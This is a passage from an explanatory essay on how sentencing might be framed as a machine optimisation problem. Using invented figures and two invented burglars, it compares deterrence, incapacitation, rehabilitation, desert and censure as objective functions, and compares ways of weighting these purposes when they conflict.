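# Machine Optimisation of Criminal Sentencing: Objective Functions and Judicial Discretion

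## Sentencing and the ways a machine can enter it

Sentencing is the stage of a criminal case when a court decides what happens to a person it has found guilty. The options usually range from a fine to community supervision to prison. In most legal systems a judge chooses, and for most offences the law allows the judge considerable discretion. Statistical tools have informed some of these decisions for decades, and newer systems propose the sentence itself. Anyone who wants a computer to find the best sentence must first define "best" in a form it can calculate, which legislatures have so far avoided doing.

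### What a court still has to settle after conviction

The legislature normally fixes a maximum penalty for the offence, and for some offences a minimum as well. The sentences between these limits form the statutory range. Discretion is the legal power to choose among the permitted sentences on the facts of the case. Facts that increase the sentence are aggravating factors, and facts that reduce it are mitigating factors.

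In England and Wales, the *Sentencing Act 2020*, most of which is known as the Sentencing Code, sets out some of the factors that affect a sentence. When assessing how serious an offence is, a judge must consider the offender's culpability, meaning how far the offender is to blame, and the harm that the offence caused, was intended to cause or might foreseeably have caused. Offending while on bail makes the offence more serious. So does an earlier conviction, if the judge thinks it reasonable to count it given what the earlier offence was and how long ago it happened. A judge who treats the offence as more serious for either reason must say so in open court.

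Guidelines further limit the judge's discretion. A sentencing guideline is a published scheme for a particular offence, typically with categories of seriousness, each with a starting point and a range. English courts must follow any relevant guideline unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, and the sentence must fall within the range for the offence as a whole. The judge must also decide which category most resembles the case, but has no separate duty to stay within that category's narrower range. A guilty plea or help to the prosecution can reduce the sentence below the offence range. The *Sentencing Act 2026* adds a presumption that courts will suspend custodial terms of twelve months or less, with a separate provision for offenders aged 18 to 20.

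Federal judges in the United States have more discretion. Their sentencing guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* (2005) that the guidelines had to be optional to be constitutional. According to Donohue (2019), in *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?*, appeal courts now review a sentence only for abuse of discretion, and judges need not explain it in depth as long as the record shows that they considered the relevant factors. Donohue concludes that the judge is almost as much of a black box as the algorithms that critics call opaque.

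### Purposes without weights

Two judges can therefore apply the same rules to the same burglar and lawfully impose different sentences. Statute only partly defines the aims they are supposed to pursue.

Under section 57 of the *Sentencing Act 2020*, a court that sentences an adult "must have regard to" five purposes. They are "the punishment of offenders", the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), "the reform and rehabilitation of offenders", "the protection of the public", and reparation to people affected by the offence. Parliament amended the fourth purpose on 22 March 2026 to make clear that the public includes victims of crime. The section does not apply when the court must impose a mandatory sentence.

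Under *18 U.S.C. § 3553*, a U.S. federal court must impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to comply with four purposes. *Sentencing Factors*, a handout on the statute from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington, lists them. The first is to reflect the seriousness of the offence, promote respect for the law and "provide just punishment". The others are to deter crime, to protect the public from further crimes by the defendant, and to give the defendant any training, medical care or other correctional treatment he or she needs.

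Neither legislature ranked its purposes or said how much of one to give up for more of another. Practitioners in England read section 57 as leaving the choice to the sentencer. LexisNexis's *Sentencing powers* advises that the court should consider which of the five purposes it is seeking to achieve. American case law comes closer to requiring a calculation. In *United States v. Pugh* (2019), excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit repeated that a district court has an obligation to weigh the statutory factors, though there is no set scale for weighing them. This matters because, as Donohue observes, the purposes only occasionally point in the same direction.

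The American phrase looks like an optimisation problem: find the least severe sentence that still satisfies the purposes. The English Code similarly requires a custodial sentence to be for the shortest term commensurate with the seriousness of the offence. A programmer could not implement either rule without figures for how much deterrence is "adequate" or how many months are "commensurate" with a burglary.

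### Objective functions, constraints and proxies

Three terms from engineering make the gap easier to describe.

An objective function is the quantity a system is built to maximise or minimise. A phone's route planner, for example, minimises travel time.

A constraint is a limit the system may not cross, no matter how much doing so would improve the objective. A driver who selects "no toll roads" gets a route without tolls, even if a toll road would save an hour.

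A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing that matters. Parents who want to know whether a child reads well look at spelling test marks, but a weekend of memorising can raise those marks without improving the child's reading.

Let *x* be the facts of a case, *S(x)* the set of sentences that the law permits on those facts, and *f(s, x)* the value of giving sentence *s*. An optimising system returns the sentence *s* in *S(x)* with the largest *f(s, x)*. (If *f* measures something to be reduced, such as expected future crimes, the system looks for the smallest value instead.) The statutory range is a constraint that lawyers can state exactly, and nearly all the disagreement is about how to define *f*.

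Whether a consideration is part of *f* or a constraint affects the resulting sentence. Suppose a burglary deserves at most four years. If four years is a constraint, the sentence cannot exceed it, however much crime a fifth year is forecast to prevent. If undeserved severity is instead a factor weighed within *f*, a large enough forecast of prevented crime can lead to a five-year sentence.

Recidivism means committing a further offence after conviction. Courts and researchers cannot observe it fully because many offences never come to light, so studies usually use rearrests or reconvictions within a set period, often two or three years, as a proxy. A system that minimises rearrest is therefore minimising a proxy for recidivism.

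### Three kinds of tool

The term "AI in criminal justice" covers very different products. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) offers one classification that covers the whole system. For sentencing, the useful distinction is how much of the judge's decision the tool makes.

A risk assessment tool estimates how likely a person is to reoffend but does not propose a sentence. Donohue traces the statistical versions to American parole decisions in the 1930s and their use in sentencing to Virginia in 1994. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product. Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action* reproduces the Wisconsin Supreme Court's description of a COMPAS report from *State v. Loomis* (2016). The report contains three bars, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism, each on a scale of one to ten. The scores come from comparing the defendant with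 a group of people who have similar histories, so they do not give the likelihood that this particular defendant will reoffend. The court allowed judges to consult the report provided that it was not the determinative factor and that they gave other reasons that independently supported the sentence.

The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America* (2026), part of an atlas of AI in criminal justice, finds that state and federal courts widely use such tools at sentencing, though judges still make the decision. Donohue points out that the tools' makers did not design them to determine prison terms.

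A sentence recommender proposes a sentence, which the judge may accept or reject. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak tested one as part of a national pilot, according to The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022).

Automated sentencing is an arrangement in which the system's output ordinarily is the sentence.

The choice of objective becomes harder to avoid with each kind of tool, from the first to the last. The designers of a risk tool need only a modest objective, which is to make its forecasts as accurate as possible. The judge still decides how a forecast should affect the sentence. The designers of a recommender, however, must have settled, openly or by default, what makes one sentence better than another, because the system could not otherwise choose one to propose.

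Any of the three can run on rules written by people, a model trained on data, or a language model. Freiberger (2024), in *AI be the judge*, gives OASys as an example of the first. OASys scores an offender's risk for pre-sentence reports in England and Wales, using a list of instructions that a person could also follow by hand. A trained model extracts patterns from past cases and the sentences that followed. If armed robbers in the data always got ten years, it will suggest ten years for the next one. The patterns can be too complex for anyone to follow, and they reproduce any bias in the old sentences. A language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of general text to produce plausible continuations, and developers then train it further to give useful answers. It will propose a sentence, with reasons, for almost any case a user describes, even if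 nobody has given it a sentencing objective. American prosecutors and defence lawyers use these models for research and drafting, according to the Blavatnik School, and Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, notes that some judges are experimenting with AI to formulate rulings.

### Whether any jurisdiction has automated sentencing

No jurisdiction is known to have handed the sentencing of serious crime to a machine as of 2026. Chakravarti, who studies juries, wrote in May that AI judges may still belong to science fiction. Datzov (2024), in *AI Jurisprudence*, a paper revised in December 2025, refers to the "first adoptions of automated adjudicators" in courts around the world, but adjudication includes civil claims and other matters, and the phrase doesn't show that any of these systems passes criminal sentences. In Shenzhen, an AI system has assisted in more than 600,000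 cases, but the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 reported in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) that the principle remains that only a judge can bear judicial responsibility.

The nearest thing to an exception is England's "automatic online conviction option", created by sections that Parliament inserted into the *Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* and in force since 7 November 2023. A defendant who accepts the option is convicted by doing so, with no magistrate involved. The Ministry of Justice, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980* (2024) regulations, calls this an "entirely automated process" that issues a predetermined standard penalty. It is open only to adults who choose it, plead guilty and offer no mitigating circumstances. The offence must be minor and not punishable by prison. Ministers proposed to begin with travelling on a train without a valid ticket,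 doing the same on a tram, and fishing with a rod but no licence. A fifth of respondents to the government's consultation objected, some because no judge would take part.

It is doubtful whether the scheme has ever operated. It needs regulations that name the offences, and a draft, *The Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2024), came before both Houses in January 2024. Parliament's record lists the procedure as concluded (UK Parliament, 2024), but the version on the official legislation website is a draft, with asterisks in place of the date it was made into law.

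The government has maintained that nobody convicted this way would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", as The Legal Education Foundation records. It is still automated sentencing by the definition above, since the output is the sentence. The government's position is stronger on optimisation, because the software compares no alternatives and applies a penalty that officials set beforehand. Those officials did have a kind of objective. The Ministry wanted the process to replicate the outcomes that courts already produce, and it chose offences with enough sentencing data to give confidence in the standard penalty. Agreement with past courts is a defensible target for an unpaid tram fare, but it is harder to defend for burglary, where cases differ more and prison is possible.

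### Two invented defendants

Two invented burglars, A and B, will serve as the running example. The figures are also invented. A is 20 years old and B is 45. Each committed the same night-time burglary and has one earlier conviction, for theft. A risk assessment tool gives A a 50% chance of rearrest within two years and B a 20% chance.

If the tool's percentages are right on average, 50 of every 100 people with A's score will be rearrested. A court that treated all 100 as future offenders would be wrong about the other 50, who are false positives. Of every 100 people with B's score, 20 will be rearrested, and a court that treated all 100 as safe would miss those 20, who are false negatives. Both counts treat rearrest as if it were reoffending. The court cannot tell from the score whether A or B will be among those rearrested.

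Under the English Code, the harm is the same in both cases, and the earlier theft counts equally against both men if it is equally recent, but the men differ in age. A's youth lowers his blame, on the common view that people of 20 are still developing adult judgement and self-control, but it also raises his risk of rearrest. A program written to fit punishment to blame would give B the longer sentence, whereas one written to minimise rearrests would give it to A, provided that time in prison prevents more of his offences than it later causes.

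## What each theory of punishment would have a machine optimise

A programmer deciding whether A or B should spend longer in prison could choose among several established theories of what punishment is for. Each can become an objective function, some more easily than others. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a philosophical defence of automated sentencing, points out that every case has infinitely many properties, such as the victim's favourite brand of cereal, and that only a theory of just sentencing can determine which of them affect the sentence and how. The quantities to optimise differ greatly between theories, and some of these quantities cannot be measured.

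### Deterrence

On a deterrence theory, a sentence is justified by the crimes that the threat of it discourages. The standard mathematical version comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. The number of offences, *O*, therefore falls when either the probability of conviction, *p*, or the punishment, *s*, goes up. Society's total loss from crime is

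*L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × s × O*

*D* is the harm the offences do, minus what the offenders gain. *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment. There are *p × O* convictions, each costs the offender *s*, and *b* converts that into a cost to society. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because the money only changes hands. For prison it is above one, because other people pay for the guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

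The objective is to choose *p* and *s* to minimise *L*. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, notes that this implies an optimal amount of crime. Fighting crime is costly too, and at some point preventing one more burglary costs more than the burglary itself.

Suppose that would-be burglars are risk neutral, meaning that they respond only to the expected sanction, *p* multiplied by *s*. A 10% chance of 10 months in prison gives an expected sanction of one month, and so does a 1% chance of 100 months. For every 1,000 burglaries, 100 people serve 10 months each under the first policy, and 10 people serve 100 months each under the second. Both policies lead to the same number of burglaries and the same total time served, 1,000 months. But the second requires the police and courts to catch and convict only a tenth as many people, so *L* is smaller.

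The same reasoning favours going from 1% to 0.1%. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk neutral, the loss is smallest when *p* is close to zero and the punishment is high enough to make up for it. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the later economic work, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) likewise conclude that the best prison term is the longest one available if the state can vary the probability of detection and offenders are risk neutral.

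Economists themselves have found reasons to avoid that extreme. One that Polinsky and Shavell think particularly important is that each further year in prison may matter less to offenders than the year before, because the stigma and brutality come early and because people who commit crimes tend to discount the distant future. Suppose each month counts 2% less than the one before. Ten months then count about as much as nine months at full weight, but 100 months count only about as much as 43, so the 1% policy has less than half the deterrent effect of the 10% policy. To make up the difference, the state would have to raise the chance of conviction to about 2.1%. The average burglary would then lead to 2.1 months in prison instead of one, and the extra prison costs could exceed the savings on police.

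Another reason is what economists call marginal deterrence. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence has nothing more to lose by killing the victim. Polinsky and Shavell therefore want sentences to rise with harm, so most must be below the maximum. They concede that low sentences for lesser crimes may not deter some people from committing them.

The evidence also counts against rare, severe punishment. Becker cited two early studies of seven serious crimes in American states, which usually found that offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In his model this means that offenders like risk, so the loss is smallest at moderate values of *p* and *s*. *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* (Castro, Rubel and Schwartz, 2024) reviews more recent research and finds very little evidence that making sentences somewhat longer deters many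 people, but good evidence that making punishment more certain does.

One estimate is that California's three-strikes law, which gives very long sentences to people with earlier serious convictions, deterred about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of about $4.6 billion, or roughly $148,000 per crime. Another is that spending about the same amount on new police officers would prevent around a million crimes, at $4,600 each. Neither estimate distinguishes serious crimes from minor ones, and the second is for a policy that nobody tried, but both could be badly wrong and hiring police would still prevent more crimes per dollar.

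The moral objection would apply even if every burglar were risk neutral, so the evidence does not answer it. The ten people who serve 100 months did nothing worse than people who would serve 10 months under the other policy. They serve the extra 90 months so that the state can employ fewer police. Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, objects that a deterrence theory permits punishing the guilty more harshly, and even punishing the innocent, if this deters others. Becker considered making the punishment fit the crime, but rejected it as a complete policy because it ignores the cost of catching and punishing people. His formula has no proportionality constraint, so a large enough saving can outweigh any number of undeserved months.

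A sentencing court faces a narrower problem than Becker's because it cannot choose *p*. With *p* fixed, Polinsky and Shavell find no simple formula for the best prison term. A shorter term costs less for each person who offends anyway, but a longer one may save money by reducing the number who offend.

The theory also gives little reason to treat A and B differently. They committed the same burglary, and other burglars are deterred by the usual sentence for burglary, not by either man's risk score. But Becker measured a prison term by its cost to the offender, including lost earnings, so the same number of months punishes a high earner more. A machine that equalised punishment in this sense would give a longer sentence to whichever man earns less.

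Optimising each case separately creates a worse problem. If B's sentence alone will deter almost nobody, a machine that weighs its deterrent benefit against the cost of prison will release him. It will release every other burglar for the same reason, and soon there will be no threat left to deter anyone. Deterrence is therefore a poor objective for deciding one burglar's case, though it can be an objective for a rule about burglary. *Justice by Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on AI in sentencing, suggests that individual sentences may have little effect on what people expect, in which case deterrence should perhaps matter only when lawmakers set the permitted range of sentences.

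### Incapacitation

Incapacitation means preventing crime by confining the person who would commit it, and here the individual case does matter. The value of holding someone for *s* months is

*s × (r × h − k)*

where *r* is the number of offences averted per month held, *h* is the harm done by an average offence, and *k* is the cost of holding one person for a month. Prison accounts provide most of *k*, though they leave out what the prisoner and his family lose. To get *h*, someone has to put a price on harm. Becker's figures for 1965 show how much a price can omit: they counted a murder as the victim's lost earnings and left out any value that society places on life itself. Nobody can observe *r*, because it counts offences that did not happen.

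A designer could try to estimate *r* from the risk scores. If arrests come at a steady rate, a 50% chance of rearrest within two years corresponds to about 0.029 arrests a month, and a 20% chance to about 0.009. Suppose, using invented figures, that each arrest stands for four offences, the average offence does £50,000 of harm, and a month in prison costs £4,000. Holding A for a month then averts about £5,800 of harm, and holding B averts about £1,900. A machine with this objective would imprison A and release B.

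If A offends at a steady rate, the formula gives each month of his imprisonment the same value, so if one month is worth the money, every month is, and the machine would keep him until the law required his release. It would choose a term between zero and the legal maximum only if his rate of offending changed. If that rate fell by 10% a year as he got older, holding him would stop being worthwhile after about three and a half years.

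The answer is also sensitive to the assumption about unrecorded crime. If each arrest stood for two offences instead of four, the harm averted by holding A would fall to about £2,900 a month, and the machine would release him too, instead of holding him for three and a half years.

The formula also leaves out what happens after release. Castro and colleagues rely on a 2017 review by David Roodman, who concluded that the best estimate of the effect of additional incarceration on crime in the United States is zero. People commit fewer crimes outside prison while they are locked up, but they may commit more after release. They can learn better ways to commit crime from other prisoners, and they may be less afraid of prison once they have served time.

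A small rise in offending after release could cancel the benefit. Twelve months in prison averts 12 × *r* offences, where *r* is the person's monthly rate of offending. If prison also raises that rate by a fifth for five years after release, it adds 0.2 × 60 × *r* offences, which is also 12 × *r*. This holds for any value of *r*, so on these assumptions a year in prison prevents no crime on balance by either A or B, even though A is more likely to offend. A risk score indicates how much crime there may be to prevent, but not whether prison would prevent it.

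### Rehabilitation

A machine built for rehabilitation would minimise the chance that the person reoffends after the sentence ends. It would choose both the kind of sentence, such as supervision, a treatment course or prison, and its length. It would need to estimate the causal effect of each option. For a treatment course, this is the difference between what the person would do after taking it and what they would do without it. Only one of these ever happens, so researchers have to compare groups of people.

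Castro and colleagues report an evaluation in which high-risk people who completed cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment aimed at habits of thought, reoffended half as often as similar people who did not take part. If the course halved A's risk, there would be 25 fewer rearrests for every 100 people like him. The same course might do nothing for low-risk people like B, or might make them more likely to reoffend. A rehabilitation machine would therefore send A on the course and leave B alone.

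The estimate for A is probably too optimistic, since people who finish a course may be the ones who would have done well without it. But the forecast is better suited to this use, which is helping to decide who gets one of the few places on the course. It affects the length of the sentence only through the time the course takes to complete.

### Desert and the missing scale

Retributive theories base punishment on desert, which is what an offender deserves for the wrong done, given how serious it was and how far the offender is to blame. They give the simplest objective, which is to minimise |*s − d(x)*|, the distance between the sentence *s* and the sentence *d(x)* deserved on the facts *x*.

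Thomsen argues that a well-designed machine would come closer to the just sentence than judges do, because people are bad at weighing many factors at once and computers are good at it. He thinks people would have to program the theory of punishment by hand rather than have the machine learn from old cases, because machine learning needs examples with known right answers and there is little reason to believe that past sentences were just.

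They would then need a number of months for *d(x)*, and here the theory is much less help. A court can measure the value of what a burglar took, estimate roughly how frightened the householder was, and judge how far the burglar was to blame (though another court may judge differently), but no observation shows how many months in prison a given amount of blame warrants.

Sabera explains that retributive theorists divide proportionality into two parts. Ordinal proportionality ranks punishments by the seriousness of crimes, so that theft is punished less than murder. Cardinal proportionality concerns how severe punishments are in absolute terms. A $10,000 fine for theft and a year in prison for murder are in the right order, but Sabera notes that the fine could still be too harsh and the prison term too lenient.

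Ranking crimes by seriousness does not determine how severe their sentences should be. Suppose everyone agrees that robbery is worse than burglary. Six months for burglary and 12 for robbery respects that ranking, and so does 24 months for burglary and 48 for robbery, with the same ratio between the two sentences. Ranking more crimes does not help, because multiplying every sentence by four leaves their order unchanged. Even with a complete and undisputed ranking of every crime in the statute book, a program would have no basis for choosing between six months and 24 for a burglar. Somebody has to set at least one point on the scale by other means.

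The ranking establishes only that A, who is less to blame, should get a shorter sentence than B, not how much shorter. Suppose from here on that B deserves 24 months and A 18.

A designer who is unsure what someone deserves also has to decide which mistakes are worse. In an article on uncertainty about desert, Christopher Lewis argues that judges should strongly prefer punishing people less than they deserve to punishing them more than they deserve. Minimising the simple distance between the actual and deserved sentences does not reflect this preference, because it counts a month too many and a month too few as equally bad.

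Suppose a court believes B deserves somewhere between 12 and 36 months and thinks every figure in that range equally likely. If a month too many is as bad as a month too few, the best sentence is 24 months. If it is five times as bad, the best sentence is 16 months. There is a one-in-six chance that 16 months is too long, and five times that chance equals the five-in-six chance that it is too short. The eight-month difference comes entirely from how the court weighs the two errors, because its beliefs about what B deserves are the same in both cases.

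### Desert as a pair of limits

Under limiting retributivism, desert sets an upper and a lower bound on the sentence, since it may not determine a single one, and other aims determine the sentence within those bounds. Slobogin (2021) proposes such a system, in which the sentence range is consistent with the offender's desert and expert parole boards decide the nature and length of the sentence within it, with the aims of incapacitating, rehabilitating and deterring the offender.

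This is a constrained optimisation problem in which the machine maximises the preventive value of the sentence while keeping *s* between the two bounds. With the incapacitation figures used earlier, and without the bounds, the machine would hold A for about three and a half years and would not hold B at all. The bounds rule out both, so A gets the longest sentence his bounds allow and B gets the shortest his allow.

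The table shows the result for bounds of different widths, centred on 18 months for A and 24 for B. All figures are in months.

| Width of the bounds | Range for A | Range for B | A's sentence | B's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 either side | 16–20 | 22–26 | 20 | 22 |
| 6 either side | 12–24 | 18–30 | 24 | 18 |
| 12 either side | 6–30 | 12–36 | 30 | 12 |

Every row uses the same forecasts, harm figures and deserved sentences. Only the bounds change, and A's sentence goes from two months shorter than B's to 18 months longer. Whoever sets the bounds therefore has more influence over these sentences than the risk tool's builder.

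In the second and third rows, A serves longer than B although he is less to blame. Each sentence is within its own bounds, so checking the cases one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. A designer who wants sentences to follow the order of blame would need to add a further constraint, for example that A may not serve longer than B. The machine would then give both men 18 months in the second row and 12 in the third, where A's sentence had been 30. It could hold A longer only by holding B longer too, and with these figures the loss from holding B would exceed the gain from holding A.

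The bounds are no easier to find than the deserved sentence. An upper limit of 30 months is a claim about absolute severity, which no ranking can support. Lewis argues that, because of uncertainty about desert, existing sentencing guidelines cannot ensure that sentences fall within the range that is "not undeserved". If Lewis is right, a designer who takes the bounds from the guidelines could enforce them easily, but they may be wrong.

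### The argument against longer sentences for high forecasts

Castro and colleagues think that a forecast of reoffending should never be a reason for a longer sentence. They begin with Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin in 2013 of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail followed by supervision. The judge saw COMPAS's forecast of Zilly's risk of reoffending and thought it "about as bad as it could be". He overturned the deal and gave Zilly two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

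Their target is what they call predictive sentencing, the practice of lengthening people's prison sentences just because they have high forecasts of reoffending or rearrest. They do not object to using forecasts to allocate treatment or supervision. The central argument has two halves. Consequentialist theories, which judge punishment by its results, come first, and retributive theories follow:

1. If predictive sentencing makes sense on some plausible consequentialist theory, then giving people longer sentences because of high forecasts leads to better consequences.
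2. It does not lead to better consequences.
3. So predictive sentencing does not make sense on any plausible consequentialist theory.
4. If it makes sense on some retributive theory, then on that theory the longer sentence is a fitting response to the offence that the person committed.
5. There is no retributive theory on which it is a fitting response.
6. So predictive sentencing does not make sense on any retributive theory.

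Premises 1 and 4 do little more than spell out what the theories require, so the argument depends on premises 2 and 5.

The evidence on deterrence and on what happens after release supports premise 2. Castro and colleagues add that predictive sentencing produces different sentences for identical crimes, on grounds outside the law.

For premise 5, they imagine a driver who is caught speeding and is likely to speed again. That likelihood did not make the journey more dangerous. It also does not show that he was more to blame, because blame depends on where the tendency comes from. If it comes from a brain lesion he does not know about, he is less to blame than a driver who speeds whenever he thinks he can get away with it. COMPAS asks, for example, whether a person's parents separated and whether anyone in the family has been to jail, so a high score may partly reflect things that nobody would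 blame the person for. A's case is similar, since his youth raises his score but lowers his blame.

They next consider theories that combine crime reduction with retributive limits, and reply that longer sentences for offenders forecast to be high-risk do not reduce crime. They argue that moral education theories fail because offenders learn nothing useful from longer sentences, and that tacit consent theories fail because nobody could reasonably consent to a practice with no good rationale.

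Their last argument would apply even if one of these theories did fit. They define legal punishment as harm that the state imposes on purpose in response to an offence. The extra months are a response to offences that have not happened, so they are not legal punishment, and no theory of legal punishment can justify them.

The best reply comes from limiting retributivism. Under a scheme like Slobogin's, the burglary deserves any sentence within the bounds, and the court uses the forecast only to choose among them. Every month of A's sentence is then a response to the burglary, not to his future crimes, so the argument from the definition of punishment fails. Premise 5 is also much weaker, because the forecast no longer has to make the burglary worse. The forecast may not even lengthen A's sentence. If 24 months is the normal sentence for people like A, his forecast changed nothing and B received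 a reduction for his good forecast.

That leaves premise 2, which is a claim about evidence, and most of the evidence concerns extra imprisonment in general. If extra prison has no effect on crime on average, it may still prevent crime by some people and cause it by others, and a good forecast might help to tell the two groups apart. Castro and colleagues accept that the three-strikes law is less precise than a risk tool. They answer that no good evidence shows that longer sentences for higher-risk defendants deter enough crime to justify the extra time.

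The reply shows that forecasts could justify a longer sentence within the bounds, but not that they currently do. A court relying on it would need evidence that extra months reduce offending by people like A once the years after release are counted, and his 50% score doesn't provide that. Not everyone who wants to use the bottom of the range would start with low-risk offenders. Lewis thinks social and economic disadvantage should reduce punishment for most crimes, and that reductions should go first to the least advantaged, who also tend to pose the greatest risk of reoffending.

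### Censure

According to another group of theories, defended most prominently by philosophers such as R. A. Duff, punishment communicates censure. *Justice by Algorithm* describes an earlier version by Joel Feinberg, who called punishment a "conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". This expression of disapproval separates a prison sentence from a parking fine. Feinberg also thought it did some good, because a state that leaves serious crimes unpunished may seem to condone them. Robert Nozick added that a punishment's message to the offender is "this is how wrong what you did was", which implies that worse crimes should get more severe punishments.

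Nozick's phrase makes censure sound like a possible objective. Let *c(s)* be the amount of censure that a sentence of *s* months expresses. The machine would choose the sentence for which *c(s)* is closest to the wrongness of the crime. A would get less than B because he is less to blame. A's risk score would make no difference unless the state may censure people for being disposed to commit crimes, and Castro and colleagues argue that it may not.

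However, *c*, the censure a sentence expresses, depends on what other offenders get as well as on *s*, just as the meaning of a school grade depends on the grades given to everyone else. If every sentence in the country doubled, 24 months would in time express the censure that 12 months does now. The machine would therefore have to choose the whole schedule of sentences at once, so that worse crimes got longer ones. This is ordinal proportionality again, and it leaves the overall level of punishment open in the same way.

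If the machine also had to minimise suffering, it could set strangely short sentences. Six days for burglary and 12 for robbery keep the same order as six months and 12 months, and a public used to the new scale might understand them equally well. Some critics suggest that a public statement of condemnation could express censure without any prison. Anyone who thinks censure requires months in prison needs to explain why days or words would not be enough. Researchers could test part of this question by asking people what they take different sentences to mean.

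*Justice by Algorithm* raises a difficulty that no survey could settle. It compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy weighs each case and decides the sentence herself, while Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program that performs as well as she does. According to the paper, Joe's sentences do not express condemnation in the way that Judy's do, because he has not considered the reasons for them. If that is right and both judges sentence B to 24 months, only Judy's sentence censures him, but any function of the number of months would give both sentences the same value.

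## Combining purposes that conflict, and who sets the weights

Sentencing statutes usually adopt several of these theories at once, so a program that followed them would need a rule for cases in which they conflict. Robinson's *Hybrid Principles for the Distribution of Criminal Sanctions* describes what can happen without one. A young bank teller has stolen from her cash drawer. A judge could give her a long prison term to deter other tellers, or probation because nobody will put her in a position of trust again and she is therefore no longer dangerous. Each sentence serves one of the law's purposes, and Robinson objects that judges and guideline drafters can start with the sentence they want and then choose the purpose that justifies it.

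### Weights, priorities and limits

One way to combine aims is a weighted sum. The designer scores each sentence on every aim, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results:

*f(s) = w₁ × v₁(s) + w₂ × v₂(s)*

Here *v₁(s)* measures how well sentence *s* serves one aim, and *v₂(s)* measures how well it serves another. The weights *w₁* and *w₂* determine how much loss on one aim a gain on the other can offset.

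A deserves 18 months, but on the earlier figures a program that aimed only at incapacitation would hold him for about 42, the point at which the harm averted by another month no longer exceeds its cost. Suppose the designer also has the program subtract a fixed penalty for each month by which a sentence is longer or shorter than the deserved one. The size of that penalty is the weight on desert. At 18 months, holding A for another month still brings a net gain of about £950 before the penalty. With a penalty of £500, the program therefore holds him until that gain has fallen to £500, at about 29 months. With any penalty above £950, he serves 18 months.

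Under a strict order of priority, the program instead finds the sentences that do best on the top aim and uses the next aim only to break ties. If desert comes first and A deserves exactly 18 months, only one sentence is best, so his risk of reoffending can never affect it. If incapacitation comes first, he serves 42 months regardless of how blameworthy he is. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a paper on machines that must act without knowing which moral theory is right, uses a weaker ordering in which two theories can share a rank, so the machine needs another method to choose between them.

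The program can also pursue one aim within limits set by another, as in limiting retributivism. If desert permits any sentence from 12 to 24 months for A, the program maximises incapacitation by selecting 24. This is the same as putting desert first but treating every sentence in the range as equally deserved, so that the program uses incapacitation to choose among them.

The table gives the sentences for both men, in months. B deserves 24.

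| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation alone | 42 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, £500 per month of error | 29 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, £1,000 per month of error | 18 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, £3,000 per month of error | 18 | 24 |
| Strict priority, desert first | 18 | 24 |
| Incapacitation within six months of desert | 24 | 18 |

At a price of £1,000, A serves exactly the sentence he deserves, while B, who is more to blame, goes free. Holding B costs £2,100 a month more than the harm it prevents, and the price is too low to outweigh that. A designer who had checked only A's case would have thought the weight was high enough to ensure deserved sentences.

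Robinson's *Hybrid Distributive Principles* (2008) lists further options. The court could follow whichever purpose would result in the most punishment, which would give A 42 months and B 24. Or one purpose could determine the amount of punishment and another its form. A's punishment would then be as severe as 18 months in prison, but might consist of supervision and a treatment course.

### Treating the theories as uncertain

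These methods assume that every aim should have some influence on the sentence. Thomsen instead considers the possibility that only one theory of punishment is correct, but nobody can be confident which. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty.

The simplest response is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. Thomsen argues against this with a case he calls *Hedging*. A judge thinks there is a 55% chance that some form of consequentialism is true and a 45% chance that a form of deontology is true, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. She must choose between two sentences, S1 and S2. On her consequentialist theory, S1 is very slightly better. On her deontological theory, S2 is permissible and S1 is morally horrendous. Thomsen thinks she should choose S2, because it loses very little if consequentialism is true and avoids a 45% chance of doing something terrible.

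The principle behind this answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good or bad an option is according to a theory. The judge scores each option under each theory, multiplies each score by the probability that the theory is true, and adds the results. Suppose S1 is 1 point better than S2 on the consequentialist theory and 100 points worse on the deontological one. S2 then scores higher overall, because the difference is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 100, or about −44 points. S1 would score higher only if its disadvantage on the deontological theory were less than about 1.2 times its advantage on the consequentialist one. This is another weighted sum, but each weight is now the probability that a theory is true.

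Thomsen suggests building a sentencing program in a similar way, as an ensemble, which is a set of models whose answers a further rule combines. In his illustration, the designers give three theories a 45%, 30% and 25% chance of being true. The theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison respectively. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 = 101.25 days.

### How the penalty for error decides the sentence

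Averaging the sentences that different theories recommend is best only under a particular view of how bad different errors are. Suppose each theory recommends the sentence that would be right if that theory were true, and the program looks for the sentence *s* with the smallest expected loss from being wrong.

If the penalty is the square of the error, the program minimises

0.45(*s* − 30)² + 0.30(*s* − 180)² + 0.25(*s* − 135)².

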